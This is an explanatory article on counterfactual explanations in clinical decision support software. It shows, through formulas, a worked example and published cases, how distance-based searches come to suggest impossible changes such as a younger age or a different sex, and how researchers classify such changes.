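# Clinical Decision Support Explanations That Suggest Medically Impossible Actions

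## What explanations in clinical decision support are

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a prediction, an alert or a suggestion about a particular patient. The first systems appeared in the late 1950s and followed rules that people had written. For many newer systems, developers train a machine learning model on electronic health records, the digital files in which hospitals keep diagnoses, test results and treatments. The model then turns one patient's record into a prediction. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model works in the background while a screen shows the clinician patient data, alerts, recommendations and sometimes an explanation.

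Clinical decision support software can offer a prediction without guidance on what to do about it. In Copenhagen, a system analyses calls to the 112 emergency line and alerts the dispatcher when the conversation points to a cardiac arrest. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), in *To explain or not to explain?*, report that the alert comes with no reason and no instruction. The guidance comes from a protocol, under which the dispatcher asks the caller again whether the patient is conscious and breathing, and then decides whether to talk the caller through chest compressions.

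### From a patient's record to a risk score

Hospitals also want early warning when ward patients are getting worse. In 1990 Schein and colleagues documented that 84% of cardiac arrest patients had shown observable deterioration in the eight hours beforehand, and *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026) traces today's early warning scores to that finding. The Modified Early Warning Score gives points for how far a patient's systolic blood pressure, heart rate, respiratory rate, temperature and level of consciousness are from normal. It needs no separate explanation, because a nurse can see which reading earned the points. But the score is crude, because it uses the same thresholds for everyone, though a blood pressure of 100/60 may be normal for one patient and alarming in another. It also ignores trends, so a heart rate that has climbed from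 70 to 100 in four hours earns no more points than one that has been at 100 all day.

A machine learning model can pick up such trends, but it is hard to follow. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on 284,302 adult admissions to the University of Chicago between 2016 and 2022. The network resembles eCARTv5, a deterioration model that hospitals already use. It takes in 55 features. A feature is one input to a model, such as age, heart rate or a laboratory value, and here the vital signs and laboratory features are series of readings from different hours of the stay. The network produces a single score for the likelihood that the patient will die or move from the ward to intensive care within 24 hours. Suppose an alert goes off when the score reaches the 95th percentile, the threshold Brown and colleagues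 used.

The alert doesn't give a diagnosis or a treatment. It also doesn't show why this patient scored so high, because nobody can follow a neural network's arithmetic just by looking at it. Developers therefore add a second program that uses the model, the patient's record and the prediction to produce an explanation of that one prediction. Researchers call these explanations post hoc because they are produced after the model is finished, and local because each concerns one case.

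### Three kinds of explanation

An attribution explanation scores how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Brown and colleagues used a method named Integrated Gradients, which measures each reading against a baseline, in their case the median of 100 randomly chosen cases from the training data. For a patient record $x$, a baseline $b$ and a model $f$, the score of reading $i$ is

$$(x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(b+\alpha(x-b))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

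To score a reading, the method averages the model's sensitivity to that reading along a straight line from the baseline to the patient, then multiplies the average by the difference between the patient's value and the baseline value. The scores add up to the difference between the patient's predicted risk and the baseline's. For a high-risk patient about a day into a ward stay, the top score might go to delivered FiO2, the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes (room air is 21%). In Brown and colleagues' example, FiO2 at 25.8 hours after admission raised the predicted risk by 4.5 standard deviations more than the average reading did.

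A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the inputs that would change the model's prediction. For the ward patient, the explanation would be that the score would have fallen below the 95th percentile with a lower heart rate, a lower respiratory rate, less delivered oxygen and a higher systolic blood pressure. CoMTE, the method behind this example, searches for the fewest features whose readings it must replace with another patient's to bring the score below that threshold. In the study's five cases, it changed three to five of the 55 features.

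A rule-based explanation lists conditions that together are enough to produce the prediction. In this example, lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen) was above 1.4 at 20.4 hours, and at 25.8 hours FiO2 was above 21, respiratory rate was above 20 and heart rate was above 92. As long as these four conditions hold, changes to any other reading are unlikely to bring the patient below the threshold.

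All three explanations include delivered oxygen, but each explains something different. The attribution shows which readings moved the score and by how much, and the rule gives the conditions that keep the alert on. Only the counterfactual shows what would switch the alert off, and it has to describe a hypothetical patient to do so.

Counterfactual explanations also have an advantage in accuracy. Amann and colleagues warn that many post hoc explanations rest on approximations, which may misrepresent the model for some inputs. But anyone can check a counterfactual directly by entering the altered record and seeing whether the score falls. If it does, the explanation is true of the model, though it may not be true of the patient.

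### Explaining a prediction and recommending an action

A recommendation advises someone to do something, whereas an explanation describes why a model gave its output. In the ward example, the explanation is "with less delivered oxygen the risk would be lower". Staff control delivered oxygen through a setting on a device, so a nurse could read this as advice to turn it down, even though the patient is probably on extra oxygen because their blood is short of it. The model has picked up a real pattern, because staff give more oxygen to sicker patients and the setting therefore reflects their judgement of how ill the patient is.

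Other models show this too. *Benchmarking Early Deterioration Prediction Across Hospital-Rich and MCI-Like Emergency Triage* (2026) applied an attribution method to emergency department models and found that supplemental oxygen was among the few features that supplied most of the predictive signal.

Timing is also a problem, because CoMTE replaces a feature's whole series of readings, so the altered values cover hours that have already passed. "If the heart rate had been lower since yesterday evening" is a valid explanation of why the score is high today, but nobody can change yesterday evening's heart rate. To use it as advice, the reader has to turn a statement about the past into one about the future, usually without noticing.

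A careful clinician might make that slip partly because of the grammar. "If X were lower, the risk would be lower" has the same form as a doctor's ordinary advice, "if you lost some weight, your blood pressure would come down". A doctor who says this knows that losing weight is possible and that it lowers blood pressure, and a listener reasonably assumes that any sentence of this form also describes a change that is possible and would help. "Risk" is also ambiguous. It can mean the number on the screen or the patient's actual chance of dying. Some readers also want an explanation to suggest an action. Brown and colleagues cite earlier work by Barda and colleagues in which physicians wanted insight into a patient's condition, while nurses wanted explanations with directly actionable information.

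Attributions can lead to a similar mistake. Amann and colleagues caution that clinicians may wrongly assume that a feature with a high score is a cause. But an attribution leaves the reader to work out what should change and by how much, while a counterfactual gives a target value, sometimes to one decimal place.

### Where counterfactual explanations came from

Counterfactual explanations began outside medicine. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) wrote *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* about people subject to automated decisions and what the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, obliges organisations to tell them. Their opening example is a loan applicant who was refused on an income of £30,000 and learns that £45,000 would have been enough. The closest earlier work they found in machine learning was by Martens and Provost, who explained why a classifier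 had labelled a web page as adult by finding the words whose removal would change the label.

Wachter and colleagues set three aims for counterfactual explanations: to help people understand a decision, to give them grounds to contest it, and to show them what they could change to get a better result next time. An explanation that names a change nobody can make can serve the second aim while failing the third. One of their demonstrations used a model that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. For two of the five students, the explanation was, in effect, "if your exam score were this and you were white, you would have an average predicted score". Students can't follow this as guidance, but it gives them strong grounds for a complaint because it shows that the prediction depends on race. An impossible change is therefore a defect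 in a counterfactual explanation only when someone offers the explanation as advice.

They acknowledged that a counterfactual explanation describes what a system believes, and that the belief "need not reflect reality". For example, if someone trusts a colleague because he is a Capricorn, she would not trust him if he had a different star sign. This explains her trust completely but does not show whether he deserves it.

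In their second demonstration, Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network on a dataset about diabetes among women of Pima heritage. It used eight features, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. They then asked what would have to be different for a woman to have a risk score of 0.5. One answer was a two-hour serum insulin level of 154.3, which would give a score of 0.51. They compared such sentences to the way doctors already talk about risk factors. They conceded that the method treats features as independent of one another and uses no causal model, but argued that a person checking a record for errors does not need one and that accurate causal models are hard to build. They added that counterfactuals from a causal model might help medical professionals decide which intervention would move a patient out of an at-risk group. Clinicians would most like to use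 counterfactual explanations for this purpose, but the paper that introduced them left that work to others.

Medical authors have since often written as though the simple version were enough. *Stacked Ensemble Model With Explainable AI for Early Detection of Heart Disease* presents counterfactuals as a way to "turn vague predictions into specific actions that a person could take". In its example, a patient's predicted risk would fall if LDL cholesterol dropped by about 30 mg/dL and ST-segment depression, a dip in the heart's electrical trace, went from 1.8 to 0.4. The paper suggests that doctors and patients could discuss these changes as goals "if they are medically possible". Cholesterol is a reasonable target for treatment, but the dip is a sign of heart trouble and is not itself treated. In a real case from the paper's data, one of the changes that flips the prediction is an increase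 in age.

*Artificial intelligence in cardio-oncology*, a review of software for predicting heart damage from cancer treatment, more subtly confuses changing a model's prediction with changing a patient's outcome. It defines counterfactual explanations as the smallest input changes that alter a model's prediction, then presents them as answers to what would have to differ for a patient to avoid the damage. In support, it cites a study by Balordi and colleagues that used a structural causal model to ask whether ovarian suppression therapy causes heart disease in young breast cancer survivors. That method addresses a question about a treatment's effect, while a search for the smallest change to a prediction model's inputs does not.

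### How common each kind is

Explanations usually attribute a model's output to its inputs. Gambetti and colleagues surveyed 31 studies that tested explanations in clinical decision support with their intended users, and more than 80% relied on post hoc methods such as SHAP and Grad-CAM. SHAP scores each feature by its average contribution to the prediction over all the orders in which features could be added to the model. For images, Grad-CAM produces a heat map of the regions that most influenced the prediction.

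The most recent count for a single field comes from *From Explanation to Clinical Feasibility* (Liu and Mohd Sharef, 2026), a systematic review of decision support for stroke, submitted to *JMIR Medical Informatics* in June 2026 and still a preprint. The search covered January 2019 to April 2026 and narrowed 4,027 records to 74 studies. The dominant methods are the attribution methods SHAP, Grad-CAM and LIME (which fits a simple model around the case being explained). Their attributions are stable when researchers average them over a population but unstable for individual patients, which is a problem because clinicians treat individuals. Counterfactual approaches are rare, and Liu and Mohd Sharef found no counterfactual interface deployed in an acute stroke workflow.

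The shortage is not due to a lack of methods. According to *Imaginative Thought*, a review of psychological research on counterfactual thinking, several hundred distinct algorithms for generating counterfactual explanations now exist. They may be especially hard to use in acute stroke, where treatment is urgent and a counterfactual takes time to read, so the finding from stroke studies may not apply to slower specialties. Brown and colleagues treat rule-based explanations as one of the three most prominent kinds, but the most common methods in the stroke studies are all attributions.

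Liu and Mohd Sharef call the problem with counterfactuals the causal-feasibility gap. A counterfactual can be mathematically valid, meaning that the altered inputs change the prediction, but clinically useless because it ignores the limits that apply to the patient. They mention treatment windows and the ranges within which a variable can be modified. For example, a stroke model that uses hours since onset could produce a counterfactual in which the patient reached hospital sooner. Liu and Mohd Sharef propose that clinicians feed such limits into the system instead of only receiving its output. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study of how cardiovascular professionals judged SHAP, counterfactuals and rules, similarly concludes that counterfactuals need feasibility constraints in clinical use to avoid misleading inferences.

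## How a counterfactual explanation comes to suggest an impossible change

A program that generates counterfactual explanations searches for the smallest change to a patient's record that moves the model's prediction across a threshold. Most impossible suggestions come from how the program measures the size of a change. The usual formulas measure how much two records differ, but not whether a patient could get from one to the other.

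### The search for the nearest record

Wachter and colleagues wrote the search as a single formula, from which many later methods start:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2+d(x,x')$$

Here $x$ is the patient's record, $x'$ is the altered record, $f$ is the model, and $y'$ is the prediction the developer wants instead, such as a risk just under the alert threshold. The first term is the squared difference between the altered record's prediction and $y'$. The second term, $d(x,x')$, is the distance between the two records. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second. In practice the program finds the best $x'$ for one value of $\lambda$, raises $\lambda$, and repeats until the prediction is close enough to $y'$.

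During training, the developer adjusts the model's internal weights until its predictions fit the patients' data. The counterfactual search instead keeps those weights fixed and adjusts the patient's data. The formula treats every feature as a number that can be raised or lowered, so it handles age the same way as heart rate.

The search can also settle on an answer that is better than those near it but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore ran it several times from random starting values and kept the best result. They noted that the other results could serve as a set of alternatives, so one patient can have several valid counterfactuals under the same model.

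Researchers use much the same search to fool image classifiers. They look for the smallest change to a picture that makes the classifier label it differently, and the change is often too faint for a person to see. Wachter and colleagues explain, informally, that such a picture seems to lie slightly outside the space of real images. They concluded that a counterfactual has to come from a "possible world", and that this matters at least as much as closeness. But their formula has a term for closeness and none for possibility. For their diabetes model, they kept each feature within the range of the training data, which rules out an age of −5 but still allows a woman of 60 to become 30.

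### Measuring the distance between two patients

A distance has to combine years, millimetres of mercury and milligrams per decilitre into one number, and there is no natural way to do that. Wachter and colleagues used the law students from their first demonstration to show how much the choice of distance matters. One student had a grade average of 2.7, an entrance exam score of 18.3 and a predicted first-year result below the average. The researchers asked three times what would bring the prediction up to the average, changing only the distance.

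| Distance | Suggested grade average | Suggested exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Squared differences in raw units | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared differences, scaled by standard deviation | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute differences, scaled by median absolute deviation | 2.7 | 34.9 |

The first answer is absurd because American grade averages normally stop at about 4. It arises because the distance is measured in raw units. Grades cover a few points and exam scores cover dozens, so a huge change in grades counts as a small step. The same distance measure gave other students fractional and negative values for race, which the data recorded only as 0 or 1.

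Wachter and colleagues recommended the distance in the last row as a sensible first choice, to be refined for each subject. For each feature $k$ it divides the change by the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical gap between one person's value and the middle value:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

Adding up absolute differences tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short. Dividing each difference by the feature's spread makes a change count for less in features that vary a lot from person to person. Both properties were counted as advantages, and they are advantages for grades and exam scores.

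The second property causes trouble for age. *Stacked Ensemble Model With Explainable AI for Early Detection of Heart Disease* uses data from patients aged 28 to 77, so the search treats a change of a few years as a short step. The range is wide because the hospital treats both young and old people. It reflects differences between patients, and no patient can change their age at will.

The formula doesn't work for sex. About three quarters of the patients in the same data are men, so the median absolute deviation for sex is zero, and the formula would divide by it. The developer has to use judgement to set some other penalty for a change of sex.

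### A worked example

Suppose a model scores patients by age and body mass index (BMI):

$$\text{score}=-8+0.08\times\text{age}+0.12\times\text{BMI}$$

The software flags a patient when the score is 0 or more. A 60-year-old patient with a BMI of 30 scores −8 + 4.8 + 3.6 = 0.4. The logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-\text{score}})$, converts this score to a risk of 60% and a score of 0 to a risk of 50%.

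To clear the flag, the score has to fall by 0.4. Each year of age is worth 0.08, so five years off the age would do it. Each BMI point is worth 0.12, so 3.33 points off the BMI would do it too. (Strictly, the patient needs a shade more than that in either case, because a score of exactly 0 still raises the flag.)

The search selects the smaller of these two changes, measured in standard deviations. Suppose the standard deviation among the hospital's patients is 12 years for age and 6 points for BMI. The five-year change in age is 5/12, or 0.42 standard deviations, and the 3.33-point change in BMI is 3.33/6, or 0.56. The age change is smaller, so the explanation is "be 55".

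The arithmetic generalises. If a feature has weight $w_k$ in the score and standard deviation $s_k$ in the population, then lowering the score by an amount $\Delta$ through that feature alone costs a distance of

$$\frac{\Delta}{w_k\,s_k}.$$

The search tends to change the feature that moves the score most per unit of distance, which is the one with the largest product of weight and spread. For age the product is 0.08 × 12 = 0.96, and for BMI it is 0.12 × 6 = 0.72, so the search favours age even though one BMI point moves the score more than one year does. In medicine, age often has the largest product. The risk of many serious diseases climbs steadily over a lifetime, which makes the weight large, and adult patients cover a wide range of ages, which makes the spread large.

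The explanation can change with small decisions by the developer and with the patient population, neither of which reflects what the patient can change. If the search uses squared differences instead of absolute ones, it divides the change between the two features, and the explanation becomes "be 56.8 with a BMI of 28.8". With raw units, 3.33 BMI points is less than 5 years, so the explanation suggests losing weight. But if age were recorded in decades, the change in age would be only 0.5, and the explanation would again suggest being younger. In a clinic where nearly everyone is about 60 and the standard deviation of age is 3 years, the same five years would be 1.67 standard deviations, and the change in BMI would be much smaller by comparison.

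### A penalty that did not hold

*Realistic Counterfactual Explanations by Learned Relations* (Xiang and Lenskiy, 2022) reports an early documented case of this problem, using the same Pima diabetes data as Wachter and colleagues. Xiang and Lenskiy dropped records with missing values, which left 336 of the 768, and used seven features: number of pregnancies, glucose, blood pressure, skin thickness, insulin, BMI and age.

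The researchers were mainly concerned that ordinary methods ignore how features vary together. They argued that an explanation should not suggest lowering blood pressure while raising BMI, or the reverse, because the two tend to rise and fall together. They trained one neural network to learn such relationships from the records and a second to alter a patient's record while keeping to those relationships.

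Before running the counterfactual search, the researchers saw in the data that younger women were less likely to have diabetes. They expected the search to lower patients' ages, so they added a penalty for any decrease in age. Nearly a third of the counterfactuals lowered age anyway. One changed a 26-year-old with diabetes into an 18-year-old with a lower glucose level and a slightly lower BMI, though the dataset includes no one under 21. Some counterfactuals also reduced the number of times a patient had been pregnant, which cannot decrease.

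Xiang and Lenskiy report that almost all the counterfactuals for women with diabetes reduced their age, while those for healthy women mostly raised it. This is consistent with the overall figure of nearly a third, since about 35% of the women in the full dataset had diabetes. The overall figure therefore understates the problem for the patients a doctor would most want to help.

The penalty failed because it only adds to the cost of a change, and a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. In the worked example, a penalty that adds 20% to the cost of each year raises the cost of "be 55" from 0.42 to 0.50. That is still less than the 0.56 for BMI, so the search still suggests "be 55". The penalty changes the answer only when it adds more than a third. In a simple weighted sum like this, a single penalty would work for every patient. In a neural network, the influence of age can differ between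 patients, so a penalty that is strong enough for one may be too weak for another. A hard constraint avoids the problem because the search cannot break it, but Xiang and Lenskiy left such constraints to future work.

Learning the relationships between features did not help either, and there is a reason to expect that. In the data, youth and good health go together. A method built to preserve such patterns has no objection to a patient who becomes healthier and younger at once. One of the measures by which Xiang and Lenskiy judged their method, the Mahalanobis distance, has the same weakness:

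$$D(x,x')=\sqrt{(x-x')^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-x')}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how features vary together, so a change that follows the usual pattern counts as shorter than one that goes against it. Suppose the model in the worked example ignored age, and that age and BMI had a correlation of 0.3 among the hospital's patients. The patient would still need to lose 3.33 BMI points to clear the flag. But the nearest record by this distance would also be two years younger, because lighter patients in such a population tend to be younger. The explanation would include a lower age even though the model did not use age.

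### Altered ages and sexes in recent papers

Medical papers from 2025 and 2026 still include counterfactuals that change things nobody can change. Each paper usually has only one or two such examples, so they can't show how often this happens, but authors chose these examples for publication.

Several of the papers use or recommend a tool named DiCE, short for Diverse Counterfactual Explanations. Wachter and colleagues had warned that a single counterfactual might name something a person cannot alter even when other changes would work, and they suggested offering several different ones. DiCE does this by searching for a whole set at once. *Breast Cancer Prediction Using Rotation Forest Algorithm* gives its objective as

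$$\arg\min_{c_1,\dots,c_k}\;\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}L\big(h(c_j),t\big)+\frac{\alpha}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}D(c_j,z)-\beta\,V(c_1,\dots,c_k)$$

where $z$ is the patient's record, $c_1$ to $c_k$ are the altered records, $h$ is the model and $t$ is the prediction the user wants. The term $L$ grows when an altered record fails to get that prediction, and $D$ is the distance from the patient. The last term, $V$, measures how much the altered records differ from one another, and the minus sign rewards variety. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much closeness and variety count.

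A method can return several different counterfactuals that are all impossible. The heart disease paper, which appears to have used DiCE, gives three counterfactuals for a high-risk patient, and all three change the patient's sex from male to female. The first also lowers blood pressure. The second also lowers fasting blood sugar to 1.8 standard deviations below average, which is about −0.5 by the paper's own averages, although the data record that feature only as 0 or 1. The third also lowers maximum heart rate to 3.95 standard deviations below average, or about 39 beats a minute, when the lowest in the data is 60. The paper reports that predicted risk generally falls as maximum heart rate rises, so this drop should have raised the predicted risk. The search had probably reached inputs unlike any real patient, much like the altered pictures that fool image classifiers.

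The paper's abstract describes its counterfactuals as "minor, plausible changes based on domain knowledge", but its discussion acknowledges that a change of sex is not actionable and recommends using such results to audit the model. Every counterfactual for this patient changes his sex, so a doctor looking for something to do for him would find no usable option.

A few words of code can stop a program from suggesting impossible changes. Dave, Naik and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable AI meets Healthcare*, ran DiCE on one of the five heart disease datasets that the 2026 paper later merged. For a 67-year-old man, they gave the program a list of ten features it could vary. They left out age, sex and type of chest pain because, they wrote, nobody can change those. All four counterfactuals kept him male and 67. Later in the same paper, they tried a different counterfactual method without such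 a list on a patient with heart disease. It changed the type of chest pain by −0.81, which they rounded to a whole step and presented as one of the changes that should be made.

Protection against impossible changes depends on someone remembering to turn it on in each tool and for each feature. Some newer work does this routinely. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* set limits throughout on how far DiCE could move each feature. In *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan*, Sin and Toutounchian (2025) designed a search that can restrict changes to features such as age, sex and height.

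Methods that count changed features without measuring how far each one moves can also suggest impossible changes. *Detecting and explaining postpartum depression in real-time with generative artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a chatbot that talks with new mothers and passes their answers to a model that predicts depression. To explain a prediction, the program tries random changes to the mother's answers and keeps the version that flips the prediction with the fewest features changed. In one example, the model had predicted an 84% probability of depression. The changes that flipped the prediction included fewer problems bonding with the baby, which a mother could get help with, and a move from the age band 30–35 to 35–40, which she will reach eventually but not in time to help with depression after this birth. A simple count treats the two changes equally. The system also stores age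 as a separate yes-or-no feature for each band, which does not record the order of the bands.

The problem also occurs outside medicine and in recent methods. *CounterFlowNet* (2026) introduces a new way of generating counterfactuals and illustrates it on credit data. For a 45-year-old whom the model rated high risk, one suggestion changes the age to 21 and another to 56. An example from income data changes a man to a "wife" but leaves his sex as male.

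Counterfactuals that leave age unchanged can still make unreasonable suggestions. None of the counterfactuals printed in the breast cancer paper changes a patient's age. One of them concerns a 50-year-old woman whom the model had wrongly classified as having cancer. It corrects the prediction by raising her BMI from 38.58 to 68. Her BMI was already the highest in the dataset, and the paper cites research linking obesity to a higher risk of breast cancer.

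## What makes a suggested change impossible

A suggested change is medically impossible if neither the clinician nor the patient can bring it about. For example, no one can turn a 26-year-old into an 18-year-old. Raising the BMI of a woman who is already severely obese is possible but inadvisable, because doctors would expect it to harm her. A change can be impossible because of the feature itself, the rest of the patient's record, timing or the hospital.

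### Features that cannot change, or change only one way

*CounteRGAN* (2020) introduces a method for generating counterfactuals and tests it on the Pima diabetes data, treating three of the eight features as immutable: age, number of pregnancies and a score for diabetes in the family. It notes that features differ in how changeable they are. All three of these can change. Age rises every year, the number of past pregnancies can rise but not fall, and the family score goes up if a sister develops diabetes. But a doctor couldn't adjust any of them to prevent the disease.

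Much of a medical record can change in only one direction, because nobody can undo a past heart attack or put back a removed spleen. *ElliCE* (2026), another method for generating counterfactuals, keeps some features fixed, such as demographic characteristics and historical records, and limits others to a range or to one direction of change. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) expresses such limits as constraints on $a_j$, the suggested change to feature $j$. Setting $a_j=0$ fixes the feature, and $a_j\ge 0$ lets it only rise.

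Asemota and Hooker (2024), in *Longitudinal Counterfactual Explanations*, counted how often a search without such limits breaks them. They trained a model on hospital records to predict acute respiratory failure, using 1,350 features measured at admission, and used DiCE to generate ten counterfactuals for each of 229 patients the model had flagged. About half of the counterfactuals changed an immutable feature, such as the patient's religion or hospital ward. About 74% changed at least one feature that had not changed for any patient in the data between admission and four hours later. The counterfactuals altered 30 features on average, so each had many chances to include a fixed one. The shares may differ for a model with a dozen inputs.

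### Values that cannot occur together

Each changed value can be possible on its own while the combination is impossible. BMI is calculated from height and weight, but if a model takes all three as separate inputs, a search can lower the BMI and leave the other two unchanged. Kothari and colleagues give an example from lending, where a longer account history has to come with a higher age. Likewise, a patient can't have had diabetes for five more years without being five years older.

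Combinations that seem biologically wrong are harder to rule out. Xiang and Lenskiy wanted blood pressure and BMI to rise and fall together, but they report a correlation of only 0.27, so one accounts for about 7% of the variation in the other. A patient whose blood pressure falls on medication while their weight rises would break this rule, and doctors often see such patients.

Li, Mamouei and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical outcome prediction under hypothetical interventions*, compare the patient with similar patients. Their model predicts heart failure from British general practice records and sorts patients into groups. If no one or everyone in a group has a condition, they treat a counterfactual that changes it as impossible for that group. Between those extremes, the user picks a threshold. This is a sensible test, but it depends on the size of the group, because a condition that nobody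 has in a group of 200 may only be rare.

A suggested change can also be impossible because of a single value. *CERTIFAI* (2019), another method tested on the Pima data, produced a BMI of 10.1 for one person when the search had no limits, a level people reach only in extreme starvation. With limits on each feature, the explanation for the same person was that a glucose level 34 points lower would have removed the risk.

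### Laboratory values nobody sets directly

Glucose is an awkward target because a laboratory value is usually a result of illness or treatment. Creatinine, for example, depends largely on how well the kidneys clear waste from the blood, so nobody can set it the way a nurse sets an oxygen flow.

*Interpretable machine learning for predicting the response duration to Sintilimab plus chemotherapy* uses a model to predict how long treatment will keep advanced stomach cancer under control. For one patient, the model predicted less than 7.1 months. DiCE then searched for changes that would make the model predict a longer response. One change set serum iron to 35.17 μmol/L, and another combined a creatinine of 71.85 μmol/L with 33.79 picograms of haemoglobin per red blood cell. The iron and haemoglobin values are within the study's normal ranges (10.6 to 36.7 and 27 to 34), so a healthy person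 could have them, but no treatment sets the haemoglobin in each red cell to 33.79 picograms.

*Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, the study that limited how far DiCE could move each feature, offers a better way to read such numbers. It examines which changes in blood markers would shift a prediction of cirrhosis towards that of a healthy donor, and whether those changes match what happens to patients during successful antiviral treatment. Read this way, the marker changes are signs that a treatment is working, and the action is the antiviral drug, which isn't in the counterfactual.

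Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that counterfactual explanations are useful only if a change in a feature's value clearly corresponds to something people can do. Whether it does varies among laboratory tests. Doctors can raise potassium with an infusion and lower glucose with insulin within hours, but they have to wait for the kidneys to clear creatinine.

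### Time that has passed and means that are missing

Some suggested changes were once possible but no longer are. *Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines* (2026) includes a 56-year-old who had a cancer operation in 1965 and whose record shows nine lymph nodes with cancer. The model predicts survival. One counterfactual lowers the number of nodes to four, and another lowers it to two. The paper rates the second as more reliable because four is at the edge of one of the model's rules. It puts the probability that this threshold tightens from four to three at about 0.225, in which case the first counterfactual would no longer satisfy the rule. But the patient can't change a past finding, and the more reliable counterfactual is even further from their real situation. A hospital might still learn something from it about finding cancers earlier, but it can't help this patient.

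A closed treatment window, the limit raised in the stroke review, makes a suggested change impossible in the same way. The drug is still available, but it is too late to give it safely.

Models that use a series of readings have this problem with every earlier value. Most methods for explaining them also ignore how changing one reading affects which later readings are plausible, which Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues (2025) call a temporal blind spot in *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent*. In their example, an app for people with type 2 diabetes might suggest eating less carbohydrate now to avoid high blood sugar, which would also change the glucose reading at the next time step. Most methods instead edit the readings directly, as though someone could set their glucose at each time step without the first change affecting the second.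 Chukwu and colleagues propose changing the input at one point, modelling the effects on later readings, and then generating a new prediction. This requires knowledge of how the patient's body responds, which they accept may not be available.

Each series that CoMTE, the method behind the ward example, borrows from another record is realistic, because a real patient had it. But the ward patient's other series stay as they were, so the altered record can combine one person's calm heart rate with the blood tests of someone whose heart was racing. Chukwu and colleagues added random noise to counterfactuals for short heart recordings and found that the model kept much of its confidence in CoMTE's. They suspect this is because the replacements come from real cases. Two other methods did much worse. At a moderate level of noise, fewer than 40% of their counterfactuals still gave the intended prediction,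 whereas more than 65% of the original recordings kept their predictions at three times that level. A patient would never match every target value exactly, so a suggestion that works only at the exact values is close to useless even when the direction is right.

A suggestion can also be possible in one hospital and impossible in another. *Acute myocardial infarction prognosis prediction with reliable and interpretable artificial intelligence system* describes a tool for heart attack patients that requires the user to choose the features clinicians can influence, such as a treatment, and to set limits, such as on a drug's dose. If one of those features is angioplasty, which opens a blocked artery with a balloon, a hospital with a catheter laboratory would include it. A small rural hospital without one would have to leave it out, or count it as possible only if an ambulance could get the patient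 to the city in time.

Asemota and Hooker's example of a fixed feature, the hospital ward, is debatable for the same reason. Hospitals move patients to intensive care every day when a bed is available.

### Plausible, feasible and actionable

Researchers have terms for some of these differences but use them inconsistently. Much of the vocabulary comes from work on recourse, the steps a person can take to change a decision. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes plausible from actionable. An altered record is plausible if it could realistically be true of someone, and a change is actionable if the person can carry it out. The survey's example is a doctoral student from the Middle East who is refused a US visa to attend a conference. Students with similar academic records from other countries get visas, so the altered record is plausible, but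 the student can't change their birthplace. The heart disease counterfactuals that turned a man into a woman fail in the same way, because many women have readings like his but he can't act on the suggestion.

A series of possible steps can also lead to a state that the training data hardly cover, where the model's prediction is a guess. For example, a patient might lose a third of their weight on a drug introduced after the model's training records were collected.

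Karimi and colleagues also sort features into three groups: those a person can act on, such as a bank balance; those that change only as a result of something else, such as a credit score; and those that never change, such as birthplace. Most laboratory values belong to the second group.

Ferrario and Loi (2020), in *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events*, instead call a counterfactual feasible if it respects the causal relations between features, and actionable if this particular person can also reasonably carry it out. Lowering someone's age is not feasible, and neither is going from a high school diploma to a master's degree without getting older. Whether a feasible change is actionable depends on the person, since earning another $10,000 a year is easy for some people and daunting for others.

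The two schemes therefore treat "be 55 instead of 60" differently. For Karimi and colleagues it is plausible, because 55-year-olds exist, but not actionable. For Ferrario and Loi it is not feasible, because a person's age never goes down. Asemota and Hooker would call it implausible, because they count a change as plausible only if it respects the limits of reality. They use "achievable" for what a given person can do. These schemes differ on whether words like "plausible" describe the altered record or the route to it. Using "plausible" for the record and "actionable" for the route avoids most of the confusion, and a suggestion has to pass both tests to be usable.

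Another meaning of "plausible" could mislead a hospital that is buying software. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, a checklist for judging explanations in clinical decision support, defines a plausible explanation as one that fits the clinician's own reasoning about the case. An explanation can meet that definition and still suggest a change nobody can make. For example, "This patient would be at lower risk if he were younger" fits a cardiologist's reasoning, but the patient can't become younger.

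### Impossible and inadvisable

A suggested change can satisfy every limit described so far and still be bad advice. Xiang and Lenskiy give two examples of how their method could help in consulting patients, one of which concerns a 33-year-old woman with diabetes. Her counterfactual raises her age to 34, which is acceptable because age can only increase, and lowers her glucose from 166 to 113. But it also lowers her BMI from a healthy 23 to 18, just under the usual cut-off for being underweight, and her diastolic blood pressure from 73 to 54. She could probably lose that much weight in a year, but no doctor should want her to.

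Karimi and colleagues treat some limits on what is advisable as limits on feasibility. In one of their examples, a patient may have heart surgery only after medication has brought their blood pressure under control. A surgeon could operate before then, but doing so would be dangerous.

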